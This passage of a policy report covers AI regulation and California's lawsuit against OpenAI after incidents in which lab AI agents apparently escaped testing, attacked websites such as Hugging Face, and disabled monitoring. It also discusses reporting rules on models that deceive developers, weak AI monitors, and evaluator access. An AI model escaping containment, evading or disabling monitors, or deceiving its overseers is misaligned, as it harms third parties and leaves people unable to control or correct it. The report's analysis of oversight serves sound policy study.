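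The law regulates more of a lab's internal conduct than an ordinary product law does, but the lab writes its own framework and can weaken it later if it publishes the change and gives a reason. The law was already in force in February 2026, but it did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause that month.

The reporting rules have a gap too. In California, a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the July attack, which involved about 700 agents, met neither definition.

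New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with a shorter reporting deadline. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. These audits could matter more, because the other two states rely mostly on labs' own reports.

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting an incident | Largest fine | Does it reach internal training and testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is more | Partly, for models headed for the market |
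| California | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Partly, through the lab's own framework |
| New York | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Partly, through the lab's own framework |

The maximum fines in California and the EU differ enormously for a big lab. A lab with $50 billion in yearly revenue might save $100 million by skipping a check and launching early. California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, so skipping the check would pay even if the lab were certain to get caught. The EU's maximum for the same lab would be $1.5 billion, so skipping the check would lose money on average if the chance of that fine were above about 7%. This comparison is rough because regulators rarely impose the maximum and a lab can commit several violations at once. An order to withdraw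 a model could also cost the lab far more than either fine.

State laws may not last either. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. According to press accounts, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 or 28 such incidents, about a third of the alleged total. The total is a poor measure of severity, since an agent that reads a forbidden web page and one that takes over a server could each count once.

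California says OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI instead deliberately left out or removed the protections that its released models have, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies, including the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework.

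OpenAI had already described some of this, including the missed warnings and the lack of monitoring on its hacking tests. Much of the case will therefore depend on whether what it did was illegal and whether its promises misled anyone.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports a further allegation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

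OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. It told the Associated Press that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what its models did, and would keep working with the state (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta also had break-ins, but Bonta had said in September that his office was looking at Anthropic too (TheWrap, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*).

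No court has yet tested the allegations. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, repeated them in his newsletter on 22 November, as Reuters reported in *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, remove the alleged danger to the public and give up any profits from the conduct. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. But courts can count each misleading message separately. Johnson & Johnson had to pay California about $302 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, even though the penalty was only $1,250 per violation.

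The order to change practices could matter more than the money because a court can punish a company for disobeying it, even after the public has lost interest.

The nuisance claim could also make labs pay for carelessness before it causes a disaster. A private victim normally has to show a loss, and the incidents of 2026 did fairly little measurable damage. Bonta argues that the risk to public safety is itself the nuisance, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A court might not agree, since earlier nuisance cases in California have had mixed results. Three companies that had sold lead paint settled one for $305 million in 2019, but a judge in the state rejected a similar claim against opioid makers two years later.

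The suit may also lead other labs to publish less, because California used some of OpenAI's voluntary disclosures against the company, including its report that agents had disabled monitoring. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by making such reports compulsory, since labs could then no longer protect themselves legally by keeping quiet.

California also gains a lot from the industry it is suing. The L.A. Times cites an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but a future attorney general might be more reluctant.

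Fifteen states also jointly demanded more openness from OpenAI about the July attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### The FTC inquiry and the White House accord

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, has opened an inquiry into the whole industry, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An inquiry alone doesn't require a lab to change anything, but the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive conduct, which could include false claims about how a lab trains and tests its models. It usually can't fine a company for a first offense of this kind. It can put the company under an order, often for 20 years, and seek fines if the company breaks it.

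Leaders of major labs signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, promising that their labs would accept independent auditors. The audits could cover training as well as released products, but the accord is not legally binding, so a lab that refused an auditor would face only embarrassment.

A public promise can still have some legal force if a company uses it to reassure customers and then breaks it. California's suit relies partly on this idea. If it succeeds, labs will have more reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague. Meta's pledge to protect its models only where "commercially practicable", for example, would be hard to enforce.

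### Evaluators inside the labs

An embedded evaluator could find a weak barrier before an agent gets through it. The employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September would let evaluators watch training, speak to staff and study how a lab builds and deploys models.

The agreements OpenAI signed in November give evaluators less access. Evaluators get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the people responsible for the work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But they can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, as thezvi notes.

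| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to come out of the reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase; the scope of a second study, on monitoring, is not settled |
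| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; it can't publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

OpenAI can't ask Apollo for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. A stricter rule covers what employees tell Apollo. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but readers might never learn that the monitor was off.

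METR had wanted to analyze internal incidents and had proposed a broad survey of misalignment. The largest training run is a sensible place to start, but even a detailed study of the model's behavior there might not show METR why staff let September's run continue after an alert.

thezvi objected that nobody checks whether OpenAI keeps its own commitments, and also noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and left out Altman's stronger pledge. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired call the program a retreat from that pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, but nobody had a good answer. OpenAI reportedly fired the three for improperly sharing information during outside safety work, and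 the firings could make other employees nervous about talking to evaluators.

The agreements are still an advance over testing a finished model from outside. thezvi credits OpenAI for acting when nobody forced it to and would be happy with the agreements as a first step. ITPro gives more weight to political pressure. Either way, Apollo can now check whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, which is difficult to judge from finished models. An outsider with training records could also run Mallen's check for exposed reasoning.

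Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic has promised more access than OpenAI gave its evaluators, but it pays Accenture directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A harsh report could therefore put much more than Accenture's evaluation fee at risk.

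A lab's payment doesn't in itself disqualify an evaluator, since companies also pay the accountants who audit them. But since the Enron scandal, American law has barred those accountants from selling many other services to the companies they audit. In an open letter, a group of AI evaluators likewise argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab. Anthropic says the field hasn't settled its standards for funding, access or reporting, and the company is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

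Unpaid work can also leave a lab with some influence. METR took no money for a recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic could still review and edit the public summary, though METR approved the final text. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is awkward in another way. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He also thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work.

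An ideal arrangement would combine the access Anthropic promised with an evaluator that has nothing else to sell to the lab. It would also need to last. Apollo's project ends after four months, and OpenAI can decline to renew it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a second study of about eight weeks in early 2027, but Transluce has no right to return if the lab loses interest after an uneventful year.

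### Whether rules produce care or paperwork

Describing a barrier for a regulator takes time that engineers could spend testing it. If the regulator only reads the description, the lab may even learn to put more effort into the description than into the barrier.

This happened to some extent at Facebook. From 2012, an FTC order required the company to have outsiders assess its privacy program every two years. PwC, an accounting firm, judged Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017. Yet during those two years Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of its users. The assessments neither prevented the scandal nor brought it to light. But the order did allow the FTC to punish Facebook, which agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it.

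OpenAI already had a binding agreement with California when its agents attacked Hugging Face. In October 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared the company's restructuring on conditions that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. The agreement did not keep the agents contained, though the committee may have done good work on releases.

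The agreement also required the OpenAI Foundation to add a director who did not sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site, says the foundation did this about six weeks before the deadline, which left it with only two such directors out of 11. The site concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements "but not the intent". Companies often comply this way. But the new director was Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, so even minimal compliance brought in someone likely to ask hard questions.

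Records can also be part of careful work. Under SUBSAFE, a missing record can keep a submarine in port. A lab's list of every training job with internet access would be equally useful if someone had to approve it before the jobs could start, but much less useful if the lab filed it with an agency every three months.

OpenAI's September failure suggests that a better duty would include surprise drills, which could have exposed the hesitation that a review of the company's documents would have missed. Such tests become more necessary as labs hand more monitoring to AI, because a regulator can't tell from a description of an AI monitor how often it misses an escape. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR has told Congress that many labs rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions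 to restrain them.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to California's and New York's laws, which mainly require documents and reports. The EU can at least test a model, though this doesn't show how the lab's staff would react to an alert. The value of Illinois's audits depends on what the auditors check. An auditor who compares a framework with a lab's own description of its practices will probably approve most labs, but one who plants a fake escape and times the response could find failures at a lab that had followed every written rule. A yearly audit would also still take place after 18 quiet months, when a lab might otherwise stop running its own drills.
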